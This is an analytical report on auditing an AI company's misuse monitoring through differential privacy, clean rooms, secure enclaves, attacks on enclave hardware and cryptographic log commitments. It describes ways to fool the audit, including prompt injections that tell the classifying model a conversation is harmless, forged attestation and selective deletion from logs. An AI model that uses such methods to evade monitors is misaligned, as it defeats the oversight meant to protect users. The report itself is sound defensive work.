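Suppose the 2,000 confirmed accounts fall into four types of misuse. The noisy columns show one possible set of results:

| Type of misuse | True count | Medicare rule | Rounded to nearest 10 | Noise, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,401 | 1,389 |
| Malware | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 471 |
| Harassment | 147 | hidden | 150 | 145 | 152 |
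| Planning an attack | 3 | hidden | 0 | 4 | −8 |

Splitting the accounts by type requires no extra noise if each account appears under only one type, because adding or removing an account then changes only one count.

The fraud figure in every column would be useful to an auditor, but the count for the planned attack would be less reliable. With an ε of 1, the published count would usually fall between 0 and 6. With an ε of 0.1, it would have a 37% chance of being below zero. If there were no attack, the published count would have the same 37% chance of being three accounts or more, so the figure would be almost useless.

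Noise also grows when an auditor scales up a sample. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, the auditor found 10 misses in a sample of one in 20 and estimated 200 in the whole group. If the auditor added noise to the 10 with an ε of 1, the noise in the estimate would have a standard deviation of 28, less than half the sampling error of about 63. With an ε of 0.1, it would be 283, larger than the estimate itself. (If nobody knows which conversations were in the sample, the sampling also protects users, and the auditor may be able to add less noise.)

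### Asking more questions

Each answer uses part of the privacy budget. As the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains, the total budget for several independent questions is the sum of their individual budgets. If the example company set a total ε of 1 for the month and divided it equally, the noise would grow quickly:

| Number of questions | ε for each question | Standard deviation of the noise |
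|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |

With 100 questions, the noise would be about 7% of the 2,000 confirmed cases but nearly two-thirds of the 222 missed ones.

Without a limit on total ε, an auditor could remove the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. With 100 answers, each with fresh noise and an ε of 1, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, so rounding it to the nearest whole number would almost certainly give the exact count. The software could store its first answer and repeat it, but an auditor could get around this by rewording the question. Monthly audits cause the same problem more slowly. If each month's audit has an ε of 1, a user who is in the log all year has a total ε of 12.

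Whoever sets the privacy budget therefore has a lot of influence over the audit. A company could choose a very small ε and claim that protecting privacy made the useless results unavoidable, or it could use up most of the budget on questions about popular topics. An independent panel should set the total, and the auditor should decide how to use it, starting with coverage and recall.

### The 2020 census and its critics

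For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on a slightly looser form of differential privacy, which allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit on privacy loss. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes how the system adds noise and then generates protected records of people and homes, from which the Bureau makes its tables. The Bureau added no noise to each state's total population.

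Early test versions had an ε of 4.0 for data about people and 0.5 for housing, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). In April 2021, the Bureau raised these to 10.3 and 1.9. Users of the test data still complained about its accuracy. They found that figures were worse for tribal areas and that errors differed between large and small places, and between racially diverse and more uniform ones.

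In June 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) responded by changing the algorithm and raising the total ε to 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. It rejected requests for nearly perfect figures for each block because these would have defeated the system's purpose. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* warns that small areas in the published data may still appear to have more occupied households than people, and recommends combining areas.

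An ε of 19.61 is so high that the formula sets almost no limit. It allows a result to be about 330 million times as likely with a person's data as without it. The National Academies' report says the protection such values actually provide is "harder to know".

Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data, using its final settings for the detailed population tables, and repeated their attack. For the vulnerable group, the share of correct matches fell from 95% to 22%, about what an attacker could achieve by guessing in proportion to the mix of people in each block. When they instead swapped half of all homes, more than three-quarters of the matches were still correct. This is good evidence that the 2020 system protects against the attack they tried, but a stronger attack might do better.

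They also considered returning to suppression. Rules like those for the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used for drawing districts, and an attacker might still have rebuilt some of the hidden records.

The argument has since become political. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise in the Census Bureau's new statistical products. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. It gave no reason, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), but Bureau officials have said that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a positive shift but acknowledges that the remaining methods can reduce detail, especially for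 small areas and groups.

Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, expects a drastic loss of detail. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), he says most political mapmakers would probably find the 2030 data unusable. In September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of organisations that use census data, complained that the ban had already indefinitely postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, a large annual survey.

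The ban doesn't apply to AI companies, but an auditor who publishes noisy figures could meet the same distrust. The auditor could help prevent this by printing the likely error beside every figure and publishing the code that adds the noise. The Bureau released the code for its 2020 system without exposing anyone, though it had kept the details of its earlier swapping secret.

### OpenAI's clean room

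AI companies already publish protected statistics about their users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced a 2025 study in which its own economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations. To compare how people in different occupations used ChatGPT, the researchers needed to join usage records with employment data.

They did so in a clean room, a controlled computing environment where approved code can combine two datasets and only grouped results can leave. OpenAI required each group to have at least 100 users. The researchers could learn what share of managers' messages were about writing, for example, but couldn't see any one manager's job and messages together.

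Later studies used similar safeguards. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) linked each organisation's total use of ChatGPT to public companies' finances without any researcher reading business customers' messages. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, only grouped figures left an "eyes-off" environment, after Microsoft's own privacy review.

An attacker can defeat a minimum group size by using their own accounts, as with Clio's clusters. An attacker with 99 accounts could ask about a group of those accounts and one real user, then subtract the 99 known answers from the total. With Laplace noise and a fixed privacy budget, the attacker would learn no more about the real user than the formula allows.

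An auditor could use a clean room to measure recall against evidence from outside the company. For example, a bank might have a list of 300 email addresses that fraudsters used to open accounts with the example company. The clean room could count how many of those accounts the monitor had flagged, without showing the bank's list to the company or the company's log to the bank. If the monitor had flagged 240 of them, recall for these cases would be 80%.

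OpenAI's minimum of 100 would block this result, because anyone could calculate from it that the monitor had missed 60 accounts, fewer than 100. Adding noise with an ε of 1 would allow the result to be published, and the published recall would usually be between 79% and 81%. Cases that a bank notices are not typical of all fraud, but the company could not have chosen them to make its monitor look good.

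### Rare and serious misuse

The example company might find thousands of fraudsters in a month but only one group planning an attack. Under the Medicare rule, a public report would look the same whether that group involved one account or ten. If the report gave a noisy count of 4 instead, the company could dismiss the figure as chance, and with an ε of 0.1 that explanation would be plausible.

Combining several months' counts helps a little. If three accounts a month were involved in planning attacks, the yearly total would be 36, which is large enough to publish under the Medicare rule and much larger than the noise added at an ε of 1. But a yearly figure might arrive long after the public needed to know that the monitoring had failed, and some kinds of misuse may happen only once.

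The auditor could see the exact count in a secure room and publish only the protected figure. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could receive the exact count too. People in the small group would have less privacy, but only from a few people who can be penalized for revealing what they learn. The auditor would still have to examine the company's records to find out whether it handled the incident properly, because a count of three accounts doesn't show when the monitor detected them or what the company did next.

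### Correct calculations on false records

Differential privacy does not show that a result is true. If the example company deleted 1,000 of its 2,000 confirmed cases before the calculation, the software would report about 1,000, and the privacy guarantee would still hold.

Missing records can distort even properly protected statistics. Medicare's research files, for example, once left out claims related to the treatment of substance-use disorders. The Incidental Economist's *More on how much data CMS is suppressing* reports that about 4% to 5% of inpatient claims were missing, and up to 8% in files from Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. A researcher studying addiction could have followed every rule about small counts and still reached the wrong conclusion. Researchers could find out about this gap, but an AI company might keep its deletions secret.

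A company that generates the noise can also cheat without changing any records. At an ε of 0.1, it could generate 20 noisy versions of the number of missed cases and publish the lowest, which would typically be about 27 below the truth. To prevent this, the company could lock in a secret random number before the auditor supplies another, and the software could generate the noise from both. Because the company's number stays secret, the auditor couldn't calculate the noise and subtract it. The auditor would still need separate cryptographic proof that the software had used the genuine log.

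## Secure enclaves that run agreed audit code

An auditor who sends code to the example company's computers can't see what happens to it there. The company could run different code or invent a result. A secure enclave makes both kinds of cheating much harder. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. Inside an enclave, an AI model could read 50,000 private conversations without any person seeing them.

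### How an enclave works

The operator of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory. An enclave prevents this with encryption built into the processor. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that the chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

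Intel's current version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both protect a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary programs can run inside. Nvidia's H100 chips extend the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), which run AI models far faster than ordinary processors.

Encryption alone would not show the auditor which program was reading the conversations. For that, the chip provides remote attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside the enclave. It works like this:

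1. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software, from the firmware up to the audit program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the company can't reuse an old statement.
3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.
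4. The auditor compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. If they all match, the auditor encrypts data with the enclave's public key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

The comparison is only useful if the auditor knows what code the expected fingerprints represent. Developers can arrange this by publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program with the same fingerprint. Without a reproducible build, the auditor would know that the software hadn't changed but not what it did. The chip's firmware is secret, so everyone has to trust Intel or AMD for that layer.

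A program with the right fingerprint could still leak data. If it accepted remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change it. Operating systems for enclaves therefore disable remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and the programs on them can send only certain messages.

Data can also be stored encrypted and decrypted only inside an approved enclave. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes how Google does this in its system for studying how people use AI. A key service, which runs in its own enclave, holds the decryption keys. Each piece of data has an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the privacy settings they must use. The key service releases a key only to an enclave whose attestation matches the policy. Google has to enter the policies and the key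 service's software in a public log, where outsiders can check them.

### One audit of the example company's log

Suppose the auditor wants to repeat the earlier search for missed cases on 50,000 of the 1 million unflagged conversations that a broad classifier picked out as suspicious. The auditor writes the program and tests it on invented conversations. The company's engineers check that it can't copy text out. The signed version includes the open AI model that will read the conversations, the written definition of serious misuse and the exact form of the output. If either side later changed a word of the definition, the fingerprint would no longer match.

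The company starts the enclave, both sides check the attestation, and the company sends in the encrypted log. The auditor sends in the codes of the accounts behind its 200 test conversations. Because the company never sees these codes, the auditor can reuse the accounts the next month. Each side also supplies a secret random number, and the program combines the two numbers to draw the sample, so neither side can choose which conversations the model reads.

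When the program finishes, one table leaves the enclave:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 100,000,000 |
| Flagged conversations | 20,000 |
| Test conversations found in the log | 200 of 200 |
| Test conversations flagged | 180 of 200 |
| Sampled conversations that the model marked as serious misuse | 60 of 50,000 |

The enclave signs the table together with the fingerprints of the program and the log, then shuts down. Anyone who has the signature can check that this program produced these numbers from this log.

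As in the earlier example, about 50 of the 60 marked conversations would be false alarms. The program could encrypt all 60 for the secure reading room, where a person would find the 10 real misses. The signed program should also cap the number it can send, perhaps at 200, in case the model malfunctions and marks thousands.

Even if a dishonest programmer used the table's five numbers as a secret code, they could carry only about 84 bits of information, or ten characters of text. But a single number can still expose someone, such as a count of the conversations in which a particular bus driver mentioned drinking. The company and the auditor therefore need to read the code carefully before they sign it, and the program can add noise to any count that covers few people.

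Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. If the company saw the result first, it could claim that the computer had crashed and try again with another sample. The best of five samples would typically contain about 6 misses instead of 10, raising the estimated recall from 91% to 94%. To prevent this, the enclave should send its result to the auditor first, and the auditor should count every start.

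Attestation covers the software and not the truth of what goes into it, so the auditor needs other evidence that the log is complete.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built an early version of this kind of audit for AI models (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). They wanted users to be able to check that the model answering them was the one that had passed a safety test. Otherwise, a company could submit a cautious model for testing and give customers a different one.

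The protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, the company compresses its model inside an enclave, and the enclave certifies that the smaller version came from the original. In the second, the company sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't interfere with the rest of the enclave. The enclave releases only a single overall result, which is recorded in a public log with the fingerprints of the model and the test. In the third, when a user sends a question, another enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the audited model's fingerprint, then returns the answer with a signed record linking it to the audit.

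The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly in the enclave and 52.6% on an ordinary processor, so the enclave itself made little difference to accuracy. An uncompressed version on a GPU scored 58.9%.

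Cost was a much bigger problem. The researchers measured it in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary processor, same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure matches the table, but the second is the ratio of an ordinary processor's cost to a GPU's ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). By the table's numbers, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

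If each of the example company's 50,000 sampled conversations had 2,000 tokens, the model would process 100 million tokens. At the prototype's prices, that would cost $5,800 in the enclave and $120 on the GPU. A single enclave would need almost 21 months, while the GPU would finish in under six days. The researchers expected a version with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% overhead for enclave protection on a GPU. If that holds for a large audit, cost is no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves.

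### Two pilots with AI companies

AI companies have tried enclaves with outside evaluators at least twice. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. Each side could inspect a mock version of the other's material, and both had to approve and sign the code before it ran in an enclave with an H100 chip.

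Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time working out what they were approving, even though the test was tiny and neither side had secrets at risk. A real audit program would be longer, and lawyers would probably want to review it too.

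The second pilot used real secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives the purpose as testing a model without letting its developer see the questions in advance, since a model that has trained on the questions can get an inflated score. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the two evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

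AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, on subjects including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to its questions.

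The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, gives no scores but openly describes the setup's weaknesses. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because replacing the secret parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, although Google also owned the model and the data centre. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google a good deal.

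Both pilots protected test questions and model weights, but neither involved users' conversations or a misuse monitor. Evaluators who write their own questions know that the questions are genuine, whereas an auditor of safety monitoring depends on a log that the company supplies. The pilots are good evidence that two organisations can agree on code and run it on each other's secrets, but not that a company would put its real log into the enclave.

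One of their techniques lets a company black out parts of its code before the other side reviews it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In an audit of monitoring, the example company could use this technique to run its own classifier inside the enclave, and the auditor could measure the classifier without learning how it works.

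### Google's system for private usage statistics

Google already uses enclaves to analyze real users' private data. Its Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes speech, and the developers wanted to know what people record. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that phones encrypt and upload some transcripts from users who have turned on a certain setting. Inside an AMD enclave, a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a topic, such as reminders or business meetings. The program counts the transcripts on each topic, adds noise for differential privacy and releases only the resulting totals.

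The noise protects people even from a badly chosen question. A developer could ask the model whether a transcript mentions one particular person's divorce, but the noise would hide a single "yes". Google can therefore change the model's instructions often without asking for new approval each time. The key service also records how often a program has used each upload. If an operator restarted the service to wipe that record, the restart would also destroy the decryption keys.

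The published example used an ε of 1, which is a strong privacy setting. Lagzdin and Ramage describe this as protection for each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads at most once for a given result. Otherwise the phone's owner has weaker protection, as would a person with several accounts.

The system's capacity is still small compared with an AI company's log. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that it runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, so the example company's 100 million conversations would take about 1,000 batches. Speed and memory limits also make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, five times the size of the model in Recorder. A small model can probably tell a reminder from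 a business meeting, but a disguised request for malware is much harder to recognise.

Google designed the system to stop an operator from learning about individuals. An AI company under audit can already read its users' conversations, and would be more interested in making the totals look better. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service can't stop someone from adding invented inputs. Differential privacy limits what these inputs reveal about real people, but they still change the result. If the example company had caught 2,000 cases and missed 2,000, its recall would be 50%. Adding 2,000 invented cases marked as caught would raise it to 67%.

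### An auditor in a box

A design from 2026, the "auditor in a box", gives the AI model in the enclave a larger role. The two sides write a plan that lists the data going in, every step of the analysis and what may come out. A step can be ordinary code or a question for the model. Both sides sign the plan, and the enclave will run nothing else. The model is open, so each side can download it and test the questions on it before signing. The developers have released a working prototype that runs in a real enclave.

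Their example has an AI company checking a user's chat messages. The model first compares the company's question with its published monitoring policy. If the policy covers biological weapons and the question is about political opinions, the run stops there. Otherwise the model reads the messages and answers. Ordinary code then searches the answer for personal details and checks that it covers enough people, and a last check compares the answer with the policy before the company sees anything. (The developers also propose the design for customers with zero data retention contracts.)

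For the strictest privacy, the plan can limit the output to one bit, such as a yes or no answer to whether recall was at least 80%. A weekly answer would release 52 bits in a year, enough for about six characters of text. But the auditor would learn very little, because the answer would be "no" whether recall was 79% or 20%. A company could therefore agree to this question just to look cooperative.

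The model will sometimes be wrong, so the design includes appeals. If the model marks something by mistake, its developers argue, there must be some evidence that would clear it up. The company can submit more context or propose a follow-up question, which the model evaluates inside the enclave. A public ledger records every appeal, including rejected ones, so it would show if a company kept rewording its evidence until the model accepted it. Because mistakes can be appealed, the developers say, the model can err toward marking too much rather than too little.

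In an audit of recall, however, appeals would correct only the model's false alarms. The example company would appeal against the 50 false alarms among the 60 marked conversations, and should win. Nobody would know to appeal about real misses that the model had overlooked, so the auditor would still have to test the model on cases with known answers.

The conversations may also contain prompt injections, like those in the attack on Clio. A fraudster could end a message with a note saying that the whole exchange is fiction and should be marked as harmless, or the company could add such a note to conversations in its log. Either could refine the note on a private copy of the open model until it worked every time. If the company added the note to every conversation, the auditor would notice that the model had also marked the auditor's own harmful test conversations as harmless. A note added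 to only a few real conversations would be much harder to detect.

A second model can make such tricks harder. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related system in which one model checks and rewords what other models produce. The checker comes from a different vendor than the other models, to avoid bias. Text that fools one model may not fool another, though someone with copies of both can test attempts on both.

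Some questions can't be answered from the log alone. If a user asks for code to scan a network for weaknesses, the scan may be authorized work or a crime, depending on a contract that isn't in the log. People also have to return regularly to check that the enclave still receives the company's live traffic. Otherwise, the company could run the agreed audit on a small part of its traffic and route the rest elsewhere.

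### Attacks on the hardware

All of these systems depend on the chips' protection, which researchers have repeatedly broken. In 2025, a team at KU Leuven built a module for less than 50 euros that extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers. Their attack, Battering RAM, needed only limited physical access to the motherboard.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer servers that is more serious for an audit because it breaks attestation. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and watches the encrypted data pass. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place produces the same encrypted value each time. The attacker can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to work out a secret key while the processor is using that key.

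With this method, the researchers extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel server's attestation reports, even though the server had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. They could then sign a report for software running outside an enclave and present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000. The attacker must also control the kernel, the core of the operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but a company that owns the server already does.

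Other attacks need no physical access. The Hacker News (2025) reported on RMPocalypse, in which a single write to the table in memory that should keep others out of the enclave could undermine AMD's enclaves. AMD released fixes. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack on the same table. The attacker controls the firmware that starts the machine and the software that manages its virtual machines. During start-up, the firmware misdirects the chip's own memory traffic, so the chip never sets up the table. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack works every time.

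| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker can do | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | Read protected data | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extract keys and forge attestation reports | Intel and AMD: outside the scope |
| RMPocalypse | One write to a protected table | Undermine the enclave's guarantees | AMD: fixed |
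| Fabricked | Control of the start-up firmware and host software | Read and change enclave memory, forge attestation reports | AMD: fixes released or planned |

AMD and the researchers differ on how much Fabricked exposes. The researchers report that they could read and write the enclave's memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* mentions only a possible loss of integrity, meaning an attacker might alter the memory's contents.

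The manufacturers have mostly refused to change anything in response to physical attacks. Intel repeats in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks of this kind are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them a software update could not change the memory encryption on existing chips. AMD generally takes the same position, but in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* it offers fixes for a different physical attack as an extra precaution.

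This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a large cloud provider's guarded building. It is much less reassuring in an audit, because the company being audited may own the building and employ the guards.

### Who should hold the machine

If the example company held the machine and broke the enclave, it could forge the audit. Instead of 60 marked conversations, it could report two, both real misses, and the auditor would estimate a recall of 98%. The company would also get the auditor's list of test accounts and could set its monitor to flag all of them the next month. It would learn almost nothing new about its users, because it already has their conversations.

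If the auditor held the machine, the company could not easily forge the result, but a dishonest employee of the auditor could break the enclave and read the log, which would be far worse for users than a forged result. A cloud provider that gains nothing from either kind of cheating would be the best host, but one may be hard to find because some of the largest providers, including Google, develop AI models themselves.

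Several precautions would help wherever the machine is. The auditor can refuse to send data to a chip whose firmware lacks the latest fixes. This would protect against Fabricked once AMD's fixes are installed. Chuang and colleagues suggest guarding against physical attacks by checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only chips known to be in safe places. An auditor could record the chip's identity, seal the server's case and inspect the seal after the audit.

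Even without breaking the encryption, an operator can see how long the enclave runs, how large its encrypted messages are and which parts of memory it uses. Cheu and colleagues say that preventing such leaks is still a research problem. If the program looks up the auditor's accounts one by one, the company could use these leaks to guess which accounts they are. A program that processes every account in the same way would reveal less but take longer.

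The auditor could also run the program on two machines with chips from different manufacturers and compare the results. The company would then have to break both chips to forge the audit. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking either one would expose the data. If the company holds both machines, this adds little risk for its users, but the auditor's list of test accounts is only as safe as the weaker chip.

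## Cryptographic proof that logs are complete and rules were followed

Remote attestation shows which program an enclave ran, but not whether the company gave it the whole log. If the example company removed 200 incriminating conversations first, the enclave would run the agreed program on the other 99,999,800 and sign a result that is correct only for the incomplete log. Cryptography can partly solve this problem by making the company publicly commit to the contents of its log early, so that outsiders can detect later changes.

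### Commitments and Merkle trees

A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data at a given time without revealing it. To commit to a conversation, the company adds a long random number, called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two together. If it later shows an auditor the conversation and the salt, the auditor can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Without the salt, anyone could guess a short record by hashing the words "flagged" and "not flagged" and seeing which result matched.

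The company can combine each month's 100 million hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only one. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any conversation would change the root, so publishing this 32-byte number commits the company to the whole month's conversations.

To prove that the log contains a particular conversation, the company sends the auditor the hash that the conversation's own hash was paired with, then the hash that their result was paired with, and so on up the tree. The auditor combines these with the conversation's hash and checks that the final result matches the published root. Each step up the tree halves the number of hashes, so a log of 100 million entries needs a proof of 27 hashes (2²⁷ is about 134 million). At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 864 bytes, and doubling the log would add one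 more hash. Some designs need longer proofs. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for the actions of AI agents, cites one that needs 3 KB for 80 million events.

A similar short proof can show that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so the company has only added entries. But a company could still keep two logs and show the auditor one root and its users another. It therefore has to publish each root where many people can compare what they see. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a tamper-evident record of AI policy decisions, which it calls a local evidence mechanism because the record has no public service or outside witnesses for this purpose.

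### Public logs of website certificates

Web browsers already rely on public append-only logs. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed file confirming that the site belongs to the bank. A careless or hacked certificate authority could issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. The Certificate Transparency system records certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. According to *Right to History*, the system now protects billions of certificates.

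Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which Certificate Transparency describes as a promise to add the certificate within a set period. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that without this promise, the authority could have had to wait up to 24 hours for the log to add the certificate, an emergency for a live site whose certificate had just expired. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, Chrome has required these timestamps for most public certificates since 2018, and browsers reject certificates without a valid one.

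That rejection gives certificate authorities a strong reason to use the logs. AI companies have no equivalent reason, because someone who asks for malware can use the answer whether or not the company logs the conversation. Certificates are also public, so a bank can search the logs for its own name. A log of conversations would show outsiders only salted hashes, which nobody could search to find out whether conversations involving misuse had been left out.

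### Receipts that test completeness

An AI company could send users a receipt with each reply, similar to the signed timestamp, containing the conversation's hash and a signed promise to add that hash to the log within a day. The user's app would keep the salt and later ask for the 27 hashes that prove the conversation is in the log. If the company could not supply them, the receipt would be evidence that the log was incomplete. Users could also give receipts to an auditor without revealing their conversations.

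Suppose the company drops 1% of its conversations at random and an auditor checks 500 random receipts. The chance that all 500 conversations are still in the log is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the auditor has a 99.3% chance of detecting the deletions. The test is much weaker if the company drops fewer conversations:

| Conversations dropped out of 100 million | Chance of detection with 500 random receipts | With 1.5 million random receipts |
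|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 5% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 95% |

Checking 1.5 million receipts is technically easy, since the proofs would total about 1.3 GB and apps could check them automatically. But the receipts would probably not be a random sample. People who used the model to plan a crime are unlikely to give their receipts to an auditor, and those may be the conversations the company wants to hide. The company also writes the app most of its users have, so the checks should run in someone else's software.

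A company could also keep every conversation in the log but give the auditor only some of them. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that a log operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every cryptographic check. One of its remedies is to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that a dishonest log could hide a receipt only if all the others cooperated.

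In an audit, it is simpler for the auditor to download all 100 million hashes, which take up 3.2 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop, and rebuild the root. The program in the enclave can also compute the root from the conversations it receives, and continue only if that root matches the published one. The company could then remove conversations only before committing to the log, because removing them afterwards would stop the audit.

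### Making selective deletion harder

The company can't selectively leave incriminating conversations out of the log unless it knows which ones they are. It should therefore commit to each conversation before its monitor runs, then commit to the monitor's result separately. The company could still secretly scan a conversation before committing to it. Its fast classifier already runs while the model is answering, so even a deadline of a few seconds might leave enough time for this.

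Early commitment works best for the 222 cases that the monitor missed, because the company doesn't know about them when it publishes the root. If the police trace an attack to one of those conversations six months later, the company can't secretly remove it or add a flag to make it look as if the monitor had worked.

The auditor's choice of conversations should also remain unpredictable until the log is fixed. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a way to do this in a peer-to-peer network for running AI models. After the deadline for logging receipts, someone publishes a random number. The software hashes it together with each receipt and selects the receipt if the result falls below a threshold. Anyone could check the selection. With the threshold set to select one in 2,000, the example company's auditor would get about 50,000 conversations. A missing receipt goes to a dispute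 process, so an operator can't claim it wasn't selected.

Billing records provide a separate check, because many businesses pay for each token that a model processes. If a customer's bill covers 5.1 million tokens but its logged conversations contain only 5 million, the auditor should ask about the other 100,000. Comparing accounts one by one could reveal even a few missing conversations, which would probably go unnoticed in the monthly totals because 200 conversations are 0.0002% of the example company's traffic.

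Free users have no bills, but their conversations still use computing time. Auditors could use server records to detect several million conversations missing from the log, but probably not 200, because the computing time per conversation varies with its length and with how many users a server handles at once. The company also produces both the bills and the server records itself, though falsifying bills is risky because customers and financial auditors check them.

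Billing records can also expose invented conversations, which receipts can't detect because no real user exists to complain. If the company added thousands of fake cases to improve its apparent recall, an auditor could look for matching payments, though fake free accounts would be harder to catch.

An append-only log can still allow users to delete their conversations. The company can erase the text and the salt, and the remaining hash reveals nothing useful. However, the company could falsely claim that users had asked it to delete the most embarrassing conversations. The auditor should check whether each deletion has a recorded request and whether users seem to delete flagged conversations unusually often.

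### How zero-knowledge proofs work

Once the log is fixed, the company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the log is true without revealing anything else. For example, the company could prove that a classifier with a certain fingerprint returned "no flag" when applied to conversation 48,113,902 in the committed log. The auditor would see the fingerprint, the root, the classifier's output and the proof, but not the conversation or the classifier's weights.

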